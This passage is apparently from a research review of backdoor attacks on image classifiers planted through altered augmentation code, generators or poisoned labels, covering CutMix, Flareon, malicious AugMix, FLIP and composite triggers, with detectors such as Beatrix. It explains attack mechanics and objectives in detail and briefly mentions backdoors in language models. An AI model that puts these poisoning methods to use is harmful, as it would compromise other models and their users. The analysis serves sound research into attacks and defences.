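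This might not arouse much suspicion, since unaltered CutMix also fails to improve some networks. Still, such a user would care how altered CutMix compares with unaltered CutMix, and Rance and colleagues compared the altered version only with a network trained without CutMix.

### Settings the paper leaves out

In the 2022 version, Rance and colleagues write that all the hyperparameters behind their results appear under the tables or in the appendices. For the CutMix backdoor, this is not so. Neither version of the paper gives:

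- the size of the box, or the distribution that the mixing weight came from
- p, the share of images that received the trigger
- the way the code chose partner images
- the number of training runs behind each figure

A figure in the paper shows digits altered by rotation, inversion and blur, but no CutMix example. The paper links to a public code repository, which may contain some of these settings.

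The box size affects both how to interpret the success rate and whether the attack is useful. A small rectangle would leave nearly all of a forbidden picture visible after it passed an upload filter, but the attack would have little use if the rectangle had to cover most of the picture.

Rance and colleagues describe their triggers as "semantics-preserving", which is true of blur and rotation but not of CutMix. They were probably thinking of the other transformations, because they later mention that the original CutMix also changes labels. The difference matters for the success rate because a model that classifies a blurred cat as an aeroplane is clearly wrong, but the same answer may be correct for a cat mostly hidden behind an aeroplane.

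The paper gives a trigger share of 10% only for a separate test of defences, which used the rotation backdoor. It does not confirm that the other experiments used the same share, though that would be a natural choice. A backdoor that needs a tenth of every batch is quite different from one that needs half in how much it reduces clean accuracy and how many altered images a user would come across.

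If a malicious function pasted from the same photograph every time, the trigger would be an ordinary patch trigger with that photograph as its pattern, and the network could learn the photograph instead of learning to detect mixing. The partner images are described only as "an image of class 0" or of another class, which leaves open whether they varied. CutMix normally draws new partners for each batch, so the experiment probably did too.

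Small differences are hard to interpret without the number of runs. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about 0.23 points from the choice of images alone. The gain of 0.13 points for one CutMix network on CIFAR-10 is therefore no evidence that the backdoor improved it. Retraining the network from a different random start could also shift the result. These uncertainties don't affect the main finding on the colour datasets, where the gap between the second version and any plausible clean model is about 90 points or more.

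### The lower success rate on digits

On MNIST, nearly one mixture in five failed to trigger the first version of the backdoor, and about one in six failed to trigger the second. The true failure rates may be slightly higher. If the test included the 980 zeros and the network classified all of them as 0, the success rates on the other nine digits were about 79% and 82%.

Rance and colleagues do not discuss these figures, so any explanation is a guess.

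One possibility is that the pasting is often hard to see. When a rectangle from one photograph is pasted onto another, the colours and textures usually change abruptly along its edges. But MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, so much of the rectangle's edge may have black on both sides. If the rectangle contains only background and lands on background, the image does not change, and the network receives an ordinary 7 with the label 0.

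However, boxes that miss the digit completely cannot explain most of the failures. MNIST digits occupy roughly the central 20×20 pixels, and with standard CutMix settings the box would miss that area only about 1.4% of the time. The other failures would have to come from boxes that changed very little or left a shape that could pass for handwriting.

The clean accuracy figures fit this explanation. The baseline network made 75 errors on 10,000 ordinary digits. The blur and rotation networks made 78 and 85, but the CutMix networks made 117 and 131. If some of the altered images looked like ordinary digits with wrong labels, they would teach the network to make mistakes on clean images.

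But vertical flips also produce images that look like ordinary digits, since a 3 or an 8 changes little when mirrored top to bottom. The flip network made 124 errors on clean digits, about as many as the CutMix networks, yet its trigger worked 98.51% of the time. Evidently, some resemblance to ordinary digits is not enough to make a trigger fail.

The MNIST network may also explain the result. Judging by the layers the paper lists, it has only about 50,000 adjustable weights, while ResNet-50 has more than 20 million. Because of the large batches, it also received only about 4,500 updates during training, compared with about 117,000 for the CIFAR networks. It still learned the other four triggers almost perfectly, but those change the whole image in the same way every time. A standard CutMix box varies in position, size and content, so detecting it may take a larger network or longer training.

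Training a ResNet on MNIST and the small network on CIFAR-10 would help to separate these explanations, but the paper reports neither test. It also doesn't explain why the version with a class-0 partner did worse on MNIST than the other version, even though a visible piece of a 0 should make "0" easier to predict. The gap of 3.38 points is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, but it could come from a difference between two training runs.

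### Replications

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the CutMix experiment. Two papers from late 2022 resemble it in some respects.

*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) uses composite pictures as triggers. One kind, called Mixcut, stitches together equal slices of images from several categories, ten in one example. But the composite appears to be prepared in advance and used as a trigger picture, much like the Hello Kitty picture in the earlier blended attack. A network could learn the particular content of that composite, so a successful attack would not show that the network had learned to detect mixing in general.

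*Flareon* (2022) assumes the same kind of attacker as the CutMix experiment, one who makes a small change to augmentation code. But it uses motion-based triggers that warp the image, and it leaves the labels unchanged, so its results cannot confirm or refute the CutMix results.

More recent research on backdoors in augmentation has gone in other directions. For example, *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) deals with augmentation by image generators. The cost of computing is unlikely to have kept people from repeating the CutMix experiment, since Rance and colleagues ran it on NVIDIA T4 processors, which were modest hardware even in 2022.

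## Mixed images as triggers when the attacker can only change the dataset

A dataset supplier cannot alter anyone's CutMix code, but can cut and mix pictures in advance and store them with false labels. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) came closest to testing this in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, two years before the CutMix trigger experiment. Their backdoor worked on about four in five stitched pictures. However, their attacker also ran the training, so evidence of what a supplier could do alone must come mostly from other experiments.

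### An aeroplane, a car and the label "bird"

The trigger in this attack is a combination of two classes that the network is already trained to recognise. In the CIFAR-10 version, a function called a mixer joins half of an aeroplane picture to half of a car picture and labels the result "bird". Apart from the label, this is CutMix with a box that always covers half of the picture. Any aeroplane and any car will work, so the trigger has no fixed pixel pattern.

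Each of these pictures has a sharp line where the halves meet, so a network trained on them alone could learn to predict "bird" from the line and ignore the objects. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues added pictures stitched from two images of the same class, labelled with that class. For example, half of one aeroplane joined to half of another is labelled "aeroplane".

The network learns from the ordinary pictures that neither an aeroplane nor a car means "bird" on its own, and from the same-class mixtures that the line does not either, so the only remaining cue for "bird" is the combination of aeroplane and car.

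Lin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on different sets of images:

| Ordinary images | Same-class mixtures | Aeroplane-car mixtures | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 82.7% | Not given |
| 50,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 81.2% | 98.4% |
| 25,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 82.4% | 80.8% |
| 0 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 78.7% | 79.9% |

They left out the success rate for clean networks because it was very low.

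The attack worked best without same-class mixtures because the network learned to detect the cut between the two images rather than the combination of classes. Lin and colleagues examined that network with ABS, a scanner that looks for suspicious neurons and tries to reconstruct the trigger from them. ABS produced a straight line that matched the cut, and adding this line to ordinary pictures made the network give the attacker's answer every time. For the network trained with same-class mixtures, the best pattern ABS found worked on only 22% of pictures, about the same as for a clean network.

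The CutMix trigger experiment had no such control, since none of its mixed images had a correct label. Its success rates on CIFAR-10 were above 99%, closer to the 98.4% here than to the 80.8%. The two experiments used different networks and cut shapes, but the CutMix networks probably also learned to detect the edges of the pasted box, which would still make a working backdoor, though a less selective one.

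The earlier calculation for honest CutMix, in which a small share of falsely labelled mixtures was not enough to plant a backdoor, applies only if nothing else distinguishes those mixtures from honest ones. In the composite attack, only one mixture in six had the attacker's label, but the network could use the objects in a mixture to predict its label. Correctly labelled mixtures in the training data therefore do not rule out a backdoor.

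The training set still contained no correctly labelled mixtures of two different classes, so the network might have learned to answer "bird" for an aeroplane joined to anything else. Another experiment suggests that it mostly did not. When Lin and colleagues mixed random pairs of test pictures, the most common answer for mixtures containing an aeroplane was "aeroplane", with "bird" second. Some of the "bird" answers must have come from aeroplane-car pairs, but they do not report a separate rate for the other pairs.

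### Without control of the training

Unlike a dataset supplier, Lin and colleagues' attacker could use the training code to make new mixtures every epoch and to add a loss term meant to keep the classes involved in the attack apart inside the network.

A supplier would also have to store the mixtures where people could see them. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, 30,000 of the 55,000 training images were mixtures, which anyone who opened the folder would notice. The attack on a face recognition system had a success rate of 86.3% with 467 poisoned images among about 600,000, but the dataset also contained 299,983 same-class mixtures.

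An attacker does not need to stitch images together if ordinary photographs already contain the combination. Lin and colleagues tested this with object detectors, which locate and label each object in a scene. Using COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, they trained a detector to report a traffic light when a person held an umbrella overhead. They found 836 suitable photographs in the training set. The detector scored 0.769 out of 1 at reporting the false traffic lights in new photographs, and its score on ordinary objects fell only from 0.568 to 0.566.

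They also trained a detector on people and umbrellas that the mixer had pasted together, then tested it on unedited photographs, where it scored 0.727. The test photographs had no pasted edges, so the detector must have learned something about people and umbrellas. This is the best evidence that a network can learn a combination from artificial mixtures.

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who can change labels, as a dishonest annotator could, but not the images or the training. They used the same umbrella trigger, which counts as present when the boxes that annotators draw around objects meet two conditions. The person's left and right edges must lie within the width of the umbrella, and the top of the person must lie between the umbrella's top and bottom.

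In COCO, 1,779 of 118,287 training images (1.5%) met this rule. Zhao and colleagues relabelled the people in them as stop signs, or deleted their labels to make the detector overlook them. They then filmed real people with umbrellas. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time when the pose stayed the same and more than 95% when it changed.

The attack worked only if more than 0.9% of the images were poisoned, so the attacker depends on the dataset containing enough suitable images. Such images may not be rare, since *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) found groups of photographs in public image collections that show two objects together. An attacker could relabel these photographs so that one of the objects becomes a trigger.

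So an attacker who can change only the dataset can plant a combination trigger, at least in a detector and with a combination that occurs naturally. None of these experiments tested the closest equivalent of the CutMix trigger, which would be to put varied cut-and-mixed pictures into a fixed dataset and then train an image classifier on it with unaltered code.

### How well Beatrix detected the composite attack

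*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector for triggers that vary from one image to the next. Beatrix records which of a network's internal features are active together when it processes a picture, in a table called a Gram matrix. It learns the normal range for each class from a small set of clean pictures, then flags any picture whose features do not fit the class that the network chose. It should flag an aeroplane-car mixture classified as "bird" because the mixture's features differ from those of real birds.

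Ma and colleagues reproduced the aeroplane-car attack with the original code. Beatrix identified "bird" as the target class and did not flag the other nine classes. It also detected 92.11% of the poisoned pictures at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones.

That is a good result for a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, but triggered pictures would presumably be rare in practice. If one upload in 1,000 carried the trigger, Beatrix would raise about 50 false alarms for each correct one. It also requires access to the network's internal features, so a customer who can only submit pictures and see the outputs could not use it.

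The test compared stitched pictures with clean ones. If the clean pictures were all unstitched, Beatrix may have partly detected the stitching instead of the backdoor. Running Beatrix on stitched pictures that the network classifies correctly would show how much the stitching affects its results.

### A composite as a fixed pattern

In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, the attacker blends the same composite into 30% of the training images, so the network can learn that one picture without learning to recognise mixing in general. The experiments used the stitched Mixcut composite and a Mixup composite, the average of ten pictures from different classes.

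The blending keeps the fine detail of the original image and mixes only the coarse light and colour, 40% of which comes from the composite. The attacker then changes each poisoned image's label to the next class in the list, instead of giving them all the same target class.

The table shows the results for ResNet18, a standard network, on two collections of aerial photographs:

| Composite | UCM clean accuracy | UCM success | AID clean accuracy | AID success |
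|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.71% | Not given | 94.66% | Not given |
| Mixup | 92.19% | 73.33% | 91.72% | 96.22% |
| Mixcut | 93.81% | 88.76% | 93.56% | 97.56% |

Mixcut worked better but left visible horizontal bands in the images. Ordinary pixel blending of the Mixcut composite at the same strength succeeded 91.24% of the time on UCM, so the special blending was not essential to the attack. At a quarter of that strength, ordinary blending succeeded only 34.48% of the time.

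These rates count any wrong answer as a success, even if it is not the class the attacker chose in training. A clean network might also misclassify such heavily blended images, and the tables do not show how often. Earlier researchers had used the same kinds of composite to fool unpoisoned networks. The figures therefore probably overstate how much the backdoor contributed.

### Triggers that need two things at once

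In *CASSOCK*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) reused Lin and colleagues' mixers. They wanted a trigger that affected only one source class, so they measured how often it worked on pictures from other classes. Suppose the source class is "aeroplane" and the target class is "horse". The attacker extracts typical horse features from a few pictures and mixes them into other images. An aeroplane with these features gets the label "horse", but a dog with them keeps the label "dog". Wang and colleagues call the correctly labelled mixtures cover samples.

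On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 93.46% of mixtures from the source class and 2.7% of mixtures from other classes. With an ordinary patch as the trigger, it worked on 13.7% of images from other classes, even though that attack also used cover samples. But the attack with mixed images used a special loss function, so it too required more control than a supplier has.

*A4O* (Vu, Tran et al., 2025) assumes that the attacker supplies only the dataset. Its trigger combines three weak alterations: a slight warp, faint noise and some sharpening. Training images with only one of the three keep their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the full combination succeeded 99.96% of the time. Single alterations still succeeded about 20% to 40% of the time, so training on those correctly labelled images did not completely stop them from working alone as triggers.

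In 2026, researchers extended combination triggers well beyond image classifiers:

- *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the meaning of a whole scene as the trigger for an image generator. It tests whether prompts with the subject, action or object missing also activate the backdoor.
- *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) attacks models that label every pixel. Its trigger requires both a pattern on an object and a particular property of that object, such as its colour.
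- *MetaBackdoor* (2026) attacks language models with a trigger that requires both a special word and a minimum input length. The training data covers all four combinations of the two conditions, but the word can still dominate.
- *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) attacks models that control robots. The trigger combines a starting pose with a faint pattern in the camera images. In poisoned recordings, 58% of frames have the full trigger and the wrong action, while the rest have part of the trigger and the correct action.

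None of these attacks uses cut-and-mixed pictures. Research on combination triggers has moved towards natural scenes and conditions that don't involve pasting, so it has added little direct evidence about CutMix since 2020.

### Collages, split screens and picture-in-picture

Nobody has measured how often innocent mixed images activate a CutMix backdoor, but there is some evidence on related kinds of accidental activation.

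*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested whether everyday accessories set off backdoors in face recognition. The false activation rate was high for a bandana trigger and low for a sunglasses trigger. The paper attributes the low rate to three people in the clean training data who wore glasses. Their pictures were correctly labeled, so the network learned that ordinary glasses were not the trigger, much as Lin and colleagues' network learned from same-class mixtures to ignore the cut.

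The CutMix trigger experiment included no comparable examples, so its networks were not trained to distinguish an attacker's mixture from an innocent one. The line that ABS reconstructed shows that a line alone may be enough to trigger the backdoor in a network that has learned the cut. However, ABS was searching for an effective trigger, and the edge of a real split screen might work less well.

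Picture-in-picture images seem the most likely to activate a CutMix backdoor, because they contain a rectangle showing a different scene. But the rectangle usually holds a whole picture at reduced size, often with a border, whereas CutMix pastes a fragment at full size. A split screen has one edge running across the whole image, so it is closer to Lin and colleagues' stitched pictures. Collages often have white gaps between the photographs, and nobody knows whether a network would still respond to them as it does to the CutMix trigger.

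Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, so ordinary photographs seldom activate the CutMix backdoor. However, standard test sets contain few collages, which makes this result weak evidence of how often the backdoor would activate on a service where people upload collages.

A composite trigger should go off by accident less often because it requires a particular pair of classes. Ten classes make 45 possible pairs, and the 1,283 people in the face recognition experiment make more than 800,000. Pairs that often occur together are an exception. In COCO, about one training image in 66 met Zhao and colleagues' umbrella rule, so a detector with that backdoor could malfunction in rainy weather.

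An owner can also search for a composite backdoor. Lin and colleagues proposed mixing random pairs of test pictures and checking whether some pairs lead to an unexpected class. This separated six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks from four clean ones, but it worked poorly when the test cut the pictures differently from how the attacker had. It was also too slow for the face recognition system, which would have taken more than 11 hours to test. A CutMix backdoor should be easier to find this way, because mixtures of almost any two classes would produce the same wrong answer.

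## Attacks that change only the images or only the labels

An altered CutMix function changes both the image and its label. Attacks that change only the images or only the labels help show how much each change contributes. Both kinds can succeed more than 90% of the time, but the attacker usually has to compensate by altering more images, training extra models or accepting a narrower choice of trigger.

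### Warped images with correct labels

*Flareon* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2022, later published in an ACM journal) hides a faint image warp in the augmentation code and leaves the labels unchanged. Before training starts, the code draws one random warping pattern for each class. The pattern sets how far each pixel moves, never beyond a neighbouring pixel. After the ordinary augmentation, the code warps 80% of the images in each batch by default, using the pattern for each image's label.

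Most dogs therefore get the dog warp, most cats get the cat warp, and every label is correct. The network could learn to recognise dogs by their appearance, but dogs vary, so the unchanging dog warp is an easier clue. The attacker later applies the dog warp to a picture of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. Because each class has its own pattern, the attacker can pick any target class when applying the warp, whereas the CutMix attack fixed its target class during training.

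On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 94.12% of the time when the code also ran RandAugment, a standard set of random transformations, and clean accuracy fell from 96.14% to 95.35%. Without RandAugment, the backdoor succeeded 65.91% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 78.23%. Qin and colleagues think ordinary augmentation helps the attack by making an image's natural features harder to learn, so the network relies more on the warp.

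The attack needs to alter most of the training images. The next table shows results on Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes:

| Share of images warped | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.84% | Not given |
| 70% | 57.76% | 43.75% |
| 80% | 57.23% | 74.23% |
| 85% | 56.99% | 94.27% |
| 90% | 55.06% | 96.57% |

By contrast, the rotation backdoor of Rance and colleagues, which did change labels, worked on every triggered CIFAR-10 image with only 10% of the training images altered. The triggers and datasets differ, but the gap makes sense because only the rotation can explain a rotated cat's false label. If a warped cat is still labeled "cat", the network can learn the label from the cat itself and may never need the warp.

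Although Flareon returns the labels unchanged, it has to read them, which most augmentations do not need to do.

### A generator that replaces the picture

A label can also become wrong when the image changes. The second attack by Rance and colleagues uses DAGAN, an image generator that takes a training image and produces another of the same class. They trained an altered version on handwritten digits. Given a 1, it sometimes produced another 1 and sometimes a 0 with a trigger pattern. The training program labelled both results "1" because the generator was supposed to preserve the class. A classifier trained on this output learned to classify a 0 with the pattern as a 1.

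Rance and colleagues call this a clean-label attack because the code never modifies a label. However, an attacker who can replace a whole picture can make its existing label false. Anyone who looked at the generated pictures would find zeros labelled "1", so this is a dirty-label attack by the usual definition.

On MNIST, the backdoor worked 99.65% of the time, but clean accuracy fell from 99.25% to 83.30%, about 22 times as many errors. A customer who tested the model would almost certainly notice. These results came from the best of three settings, which differed in how often the generator added the trigger. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, clean accuracy fell by at least 31 points in every setting.

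The baseline network was trained without any generator, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the backdoor and how much a DAGAN without the backdoor would have caused. Rance and colleagues suggest that DAGAN was a poor choice because it learns to copy an image's features without needing its class, while the backdoor requires it to recognise one particular class.

The attack's one advantage over altered CutMix is that reading the code won't reveal the backdoor, because it is in the generator's weights. A reviewer has to look at the images the generator produces to find it.

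### Imitating a poisoned gradient

A third approach leaves every picture plausible and every label correct. It works because each training batch affects the network only through the gradient, the list of numbers that determines how much each weight changes. If a harmless batch produces nearly the same gradient as a poisoned batch, it will change the network in nearly the same way.

In 2021, Shumailov and others used this idea in the Batch Order Backdoor, which changes neither images nor labels. As Rance and colleagues describe it, the attacker makes a poisoned batch, with triggers and false labels, but never trains the victim's model on it. The attacker then tries many random arrangements of the clean images and picks the one whose gradient is closest to the poisoned batch's.

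Rance and colleagues replaced the random search with AugMix. Standard AugMix makes several altered copies of an image, averages them with random weights and blends the result with the original. The malicious version chooses those weights to make the gradient of a clean batch resemble that of a poisoned one. It first poisons a copy of the batch and calculates its gradient, g_poison, on a substitute model, because the attacker has no access to the real one. It then applies AugMix to the clean batch with random weights w and calculates the gradient, g(w), on the same substitute. The distance between the two, ‖g_poison − g(w)‖, varies smoothly with w, so the code can reduce it through small changes to the weights. After 200 such changes, it passes the final AugMix images to the real model with their correct labels, so the real model never receives an image with the trigger.

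In the CIFAR-10 test, the network trained normally for 10 epochs and then received 10 malicious batches. With 128 images per batch, the backdoor worked 95.77% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 4.73 points to 79.10%. Smaller batches worked less well, probably because they gave the attacker fewer weights to adjust. The best success rate was 5.2% higher than that of the Batch Order Backdoor.

It is remarkable that 1,280 correctly labelled pictures could do this. However, Rance and colleagues tested the model right after the malicious batches and do not report whether the backdoor would survive further training without the attack. The attack also makes augmentation noticeably slower, and its code contains a second neural network, which an augmentation function has no obvious reason to include. They accept that careful inspection of the code could reveal the attack.

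### Faint triggers in correctly labelled pictures

Newer clean-label attacks reduce accuracy less than earlier ones. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues study datasets enlarged with pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the generated pictures of the target class. Unlike the altered DAGAN, Stable Diffusion still produces pictures of the right class, so their labels remain correct.

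Xiang and colleagues first tried existing triggers, which change pixels directly, but these worked much less well on generated pictures than on photographs. To explain this, they added the trigger to pictures of the target class and measured how confidently a clean model still recognised that class. A network that can easily recognise the object is less likely to learn the trigger, so high confidence is bad for the attacker. On one dataset, confidence was 0.33 for photographs and 0.45 for generated pictures. On a dataset of pets, the figures were 0.29 and 0.30, so the explanation looks weaker there.

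Their solution was to put the trigger in the compressed representation, z, from which Stable Diffusion builds a picture:

z′ = (1 + w)z + b

Here the attacker uses the same w and b for every poisoned picture, adjusting them until a substitute classifier assigns the resulting pictures to the target class. Xiang and colleagues report that this increased the attack success rate by 46.43% on average, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

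An attacker may not need a generator or a substitute model. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, derived a trigger mathematically, without using any training data. They looked for a faint pattern δ that stands out as much as possible from the natural variation among images, which means maximising

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

where Σ describes that variation. The expression is large when δ changes an image in a way that natural images rarely differ. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so the best pattern makes every pixel differ from its neighbours. Under their assumptions, the exact solution is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide.

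Adding this pattern to 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, or 0.04% of the training set, gave a success rate of up to 95.72%. The pattern changed each pixel's brightness by at most 10 steps out of 255. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, poisoning 520 images gave a success rate above 83%. Those images were 0.4% of the whole dataset but, if the classes are about equally large, roughly 40% of the target class.

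Yang and colleagues argue that correct labels make such poisoning harder to audit. Their result also suggests that a clean-label attack need not be laborious or alter much of the dataset.

### Choosing which labels to falsify

Someone who labels images for a company may instead control the labels but not the images. The umbrella attack on object detectors changed only labels, but it needed photographs that already contained the trigger. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) used labels alone to plant backdoors whose triggers did not appear in the victim's training images.

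Their attack, FLIP, uses the same idea as malicious AugMix but adjusts the labels instead of the images:

1. The attacker trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, using triggered images and false labels, and saves copies of it along the way.
2. Starting from a saved copy, the attacker compares two training steps. One uses the poisoned batch, and the other uses clean images with adjustable soft labels. The attacker changes the soft labels until the two steps move the model's weights in nearly the same way.
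3. The attacker picks the images whose soft labels point most strongly to a wrong class and gives them that class as an ordinary label.

If θ is the saved model, θ′ the model after the poisoned step and φ′ the model after the step with clean images, the second stage minimises

‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²

The denominator keeps the large steps early in training from dominating the result.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker wanted trucks with a trigger to be classified as deer. How well this worked depended heavily on the trigger:

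| Trigger | Success with 300 false labels | With 1,000 | With 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patches in all four corners | 95.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Faint stripes over the whole image | 54.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Three coloured pixels | 6.0% | 21.2% | 29.9% |

With 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the training set, the backdoor with stripes reduced clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Choosing the right images to relabel was essential. When Jha and colleagues labelled 1,000 randomly chosen trucks "deer", the attack worked only 16.2% of the time. Relabelling all 5,000 trucks raised this to 94.9%, but the resulting model no longer recognised trucks, and its clean accuracy was only about 83%.

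The three coloured pixels probably failed as a trigger because changing labels can only teach a model to respond to something already in the images. Some photographs contain stripes or high-contrast corners, but few contain anything like those three pixels. Altered CutMix avoids this problem because it creates its own trigger.

FLIP also depends on knowing the dataset. When the attacker could see only 20% of the training images, even 1,500 false labels gave a success rate of 21.8%. SPECTRE, a defence that looks for statistical outliers, reduced the success rate of the stripe trigger to 1.3% when the attacker used 1,000 false labels.

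### Soft labels give finer control

Jha and colleagues also tested an attacker who can supply soft labels. This can happen in knowledge distillation, where a user trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Distillation had seemed to protect against backdoors, because the student is trained only on clean images. In one test, a teacher with an ordinary backdoor gave the attacker's chosen label for 99.9% of images containing the trigger, but its student did so for only 0.2%.

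Their soft-label attack, softFLIP, skips the final rounding step of FLIP. It mixes each image's true label with the soft label that the attacker calculated:

new label = α × true label + (1 − α) × calculated label

Suppose α is 0.8 and the calculated label for a truck image is 0.3 truck and 0.7 deer. The new label is then 0.86 truck and 0.14 deer. Whenever α is above 0.5, the true class keeps the largest weight, so someone who checks only the top class of each label will find no mistakes.

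This was enough to plant a backdoor. With α at 0.8, the stripes worked 99.0% of the time on ResNet-32, a small standard network. With α at 0.9, their success rate fell to 25.3%, but the corner patches still worked every time, even though every label in that experiment had at least 90% of its weight on the correct class.

Soft labels give the attacker finer control. With cross-entropy loss, a training example pushes the model's score for each class up or down in proportion to y − p, where y is the label's weight for that class and p is the model's probability for it. If the model gives a truck picture a 10% probability of being a deer, an ordinary label can push the deer score by only −0.1 (for the label "truck") or +0.9 (for "deer"). A soft label can produce any push in between, so the attacker can spread many small pushes over the dataset and match the poisoned training step more closely.

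The measured benefit of soft labels varied. On ResNet-18 with α at 0.8, softFLIP had a success rate of 86.1%, compared with 57.3% for a version with rounded labels, at almost the same clean accuracy. On ResNet-32, the two versions had about the same success rate with the striped trigger.

CutMix also gives the model soft labels, so a malicious CutMix function could in principle give an attacker similar control. The CutMix trigger experiment used only full labels, and no published experiment has tested how much weight the false class needs in a CutMix label for the attack to work.

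### Triggers that are already in the photographs

An attacker who can change only the labels can also find a feature that some training images happen to share and give all those images the same false label. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives the example of photographs taken on cloudy days, from which a network may learn to connect clouds with the false label.

The actual experiments used a less natural feature. For CIFAR-10, the attacker calculated a score from the nine pixels in the bottom right corner of each image, using randomly chosen weights, and gave the target label to the 5% of images with the highest scores. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker slightly adjusted those nine pixels in a new image to increase its score.

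This worked 48.2% of the time on one CIFAR-10 network and 39.1% on another. Images that already had a high score triggered the backdoor 89.9% and 62.7% of the time, respectively. That is bad for the attacker as well as the user, because the model now misclassifies these ordinary images. If about 5% of test images have the feature and nine in ten of them are misclassified, clean accuracy should fall by roughly four points. According to the paper, complicated augmentation might also severely disrupt the attack.

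Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, looked for better features. They trained an image generator to produce two versions of each picture, one with a feature, such as a background colour, and one without it. They trained a second network to tell the versions apart. The training favoured features that were easy to detect, occurred in real photographs and had little to do with the image's class. The attacker then used the second network to find the real photographs in which the feature was strongest and gave them the target label. Later, the attacker used the generator to add the feature to new pictures.

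Xu and colleagues report an average success rate of 92.1% over six datasets after falsifying 0.5% of the labels outside the target class, or 225 images on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6%. With 0.1% of these labels falsified, the attack still worked 98.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 45.9% on CIFAR-100.

Xu and colleagues found that FLIP worked poorly when the attacker guessed the victim's type of network wrongly, and that it failed on several datasets. Jha and colleagues had reported better results, with labels designed for ResNet-32 still working 98% of the time on ResNet-18. But those networks are closely related, and Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of data. Both groups say FLIP needs access to much of the training set.

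To add the trigger to a picture, the newer attack's generator needs the picture's true class. Xu and colleagues always supplied it, so their experiments do not show what happens if the class is wrong, although an attacker would usually know what is in a picture. The attacker is also limited to whatever suitable feature the generator finds in the data.

### Would changed labels give the attack away?

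*Flareon* and the CutMix experiment rest on opposite assumptions about labels. Qin and colleagues argue that an attack hidden in training code must leave labels that pass human inspection, so they consider several earlier backdoors, including BadNets, unsuitable. Rance and colleagues agree that users could check the labels after augmentation, but expect this check to work less well against a CutMix backdoor because ordinary CutMix also changes labels. They think a user would be unlikely to notice the backdoor without explicitly checking for it.

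The two papers take different positions, although Yiren Zhao is an author of both. Each position is reasonable for the function it describes, because Flareon is disguised as augmentation that preserves labels, whereas CutMix mixes them. Neither paper tested whether people or software would notice.

Qin and colleagues also require that the attack add little computation, because users can measure where training time goes. They object to the earlier attack through loss code for this reason. The same objection applies to malicious AugMix, which keeps the labels correct but needs a second network. Altered CutMix adds almost no computation, but it changes labels.

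### What control over labels adds

The table compares the main attacks. All results are for CIFAR-10 except those for the DAGAN attack, which are for MNIST. The networks and triggers also differ, so small gaps between results mean little.

| Attack | What it changes | Training data altered | Success | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered CutMix, partner from another class | Images and labels | Not given | 99.48% | None |
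| Flareon | Images | 80% of each batch | 94.12% | 0.8 points |
| Altered DAGAN | Images | About half of one class | 99.65% | 16.0 points |
| Malicious AugMix | Images | 10 batches of 128 | 95.77% | 4.7 points |
| FLIP, stripes | Labels | 2% of labels | 99.4% | 1.7 points |
| softFLIP, stripes, α = 0.8 | Labels | Up to 20% of each label's weight | 99.0% | 1.4 points |
| Xu and colleagues' attack | Labels | 0.5% of labels outside the target class | 97.9% | Under 1 point |

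A backdoor attack can have a high success rate without control over labels. The closest to a matched comparison is between Flareon and WaNet, an earlier attack that also warps images but gives them false labels. In tests by Qin and colleagues on CIFAR-10, WaNet succeeded 99.24% of the time and Flareon 98.81%, with nearly equal clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, Flareon succeeded 94.27% of the time and WaNet 86.98%. Qin and colleagues caution that the success rates are not strictly comparable, because Flareon lets the attacker choose any target class.

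Changing the labels mainly makes the attack simpler and lets the attacker choose the trigger freely. With false labels, an ordinary rotation or blur works almost perfectly, and the attacker needs no substitute model or optimisation. With correct labels, the trigger has to compete with the real object in the picture, so the attacker needs either a pattern that networks learn very easily, such as a one-pixel checkerboard, or a very large number of altered images. Nobody has tested whether cutting and mixing would work as a trigger with correct labels.

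An attacker who controls only the labels is more restricted, because the trigger has to resemble something already in the training images. An attacker who writes the CutMix function avoids both problems, because the function creates both the mixed image and its label.

As a precaution, a user could design the training program so that augmentation code receives images but cannot read or return labels. This would stop the rotation and blur backdoors, Flareon, and malicious AugMix, but not the altered DAGAN, which needs only the images. It would also break legitimate CutMix unless the user's own code calculated the mixed labels.

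## What ordinary CutMix does to poisoned data

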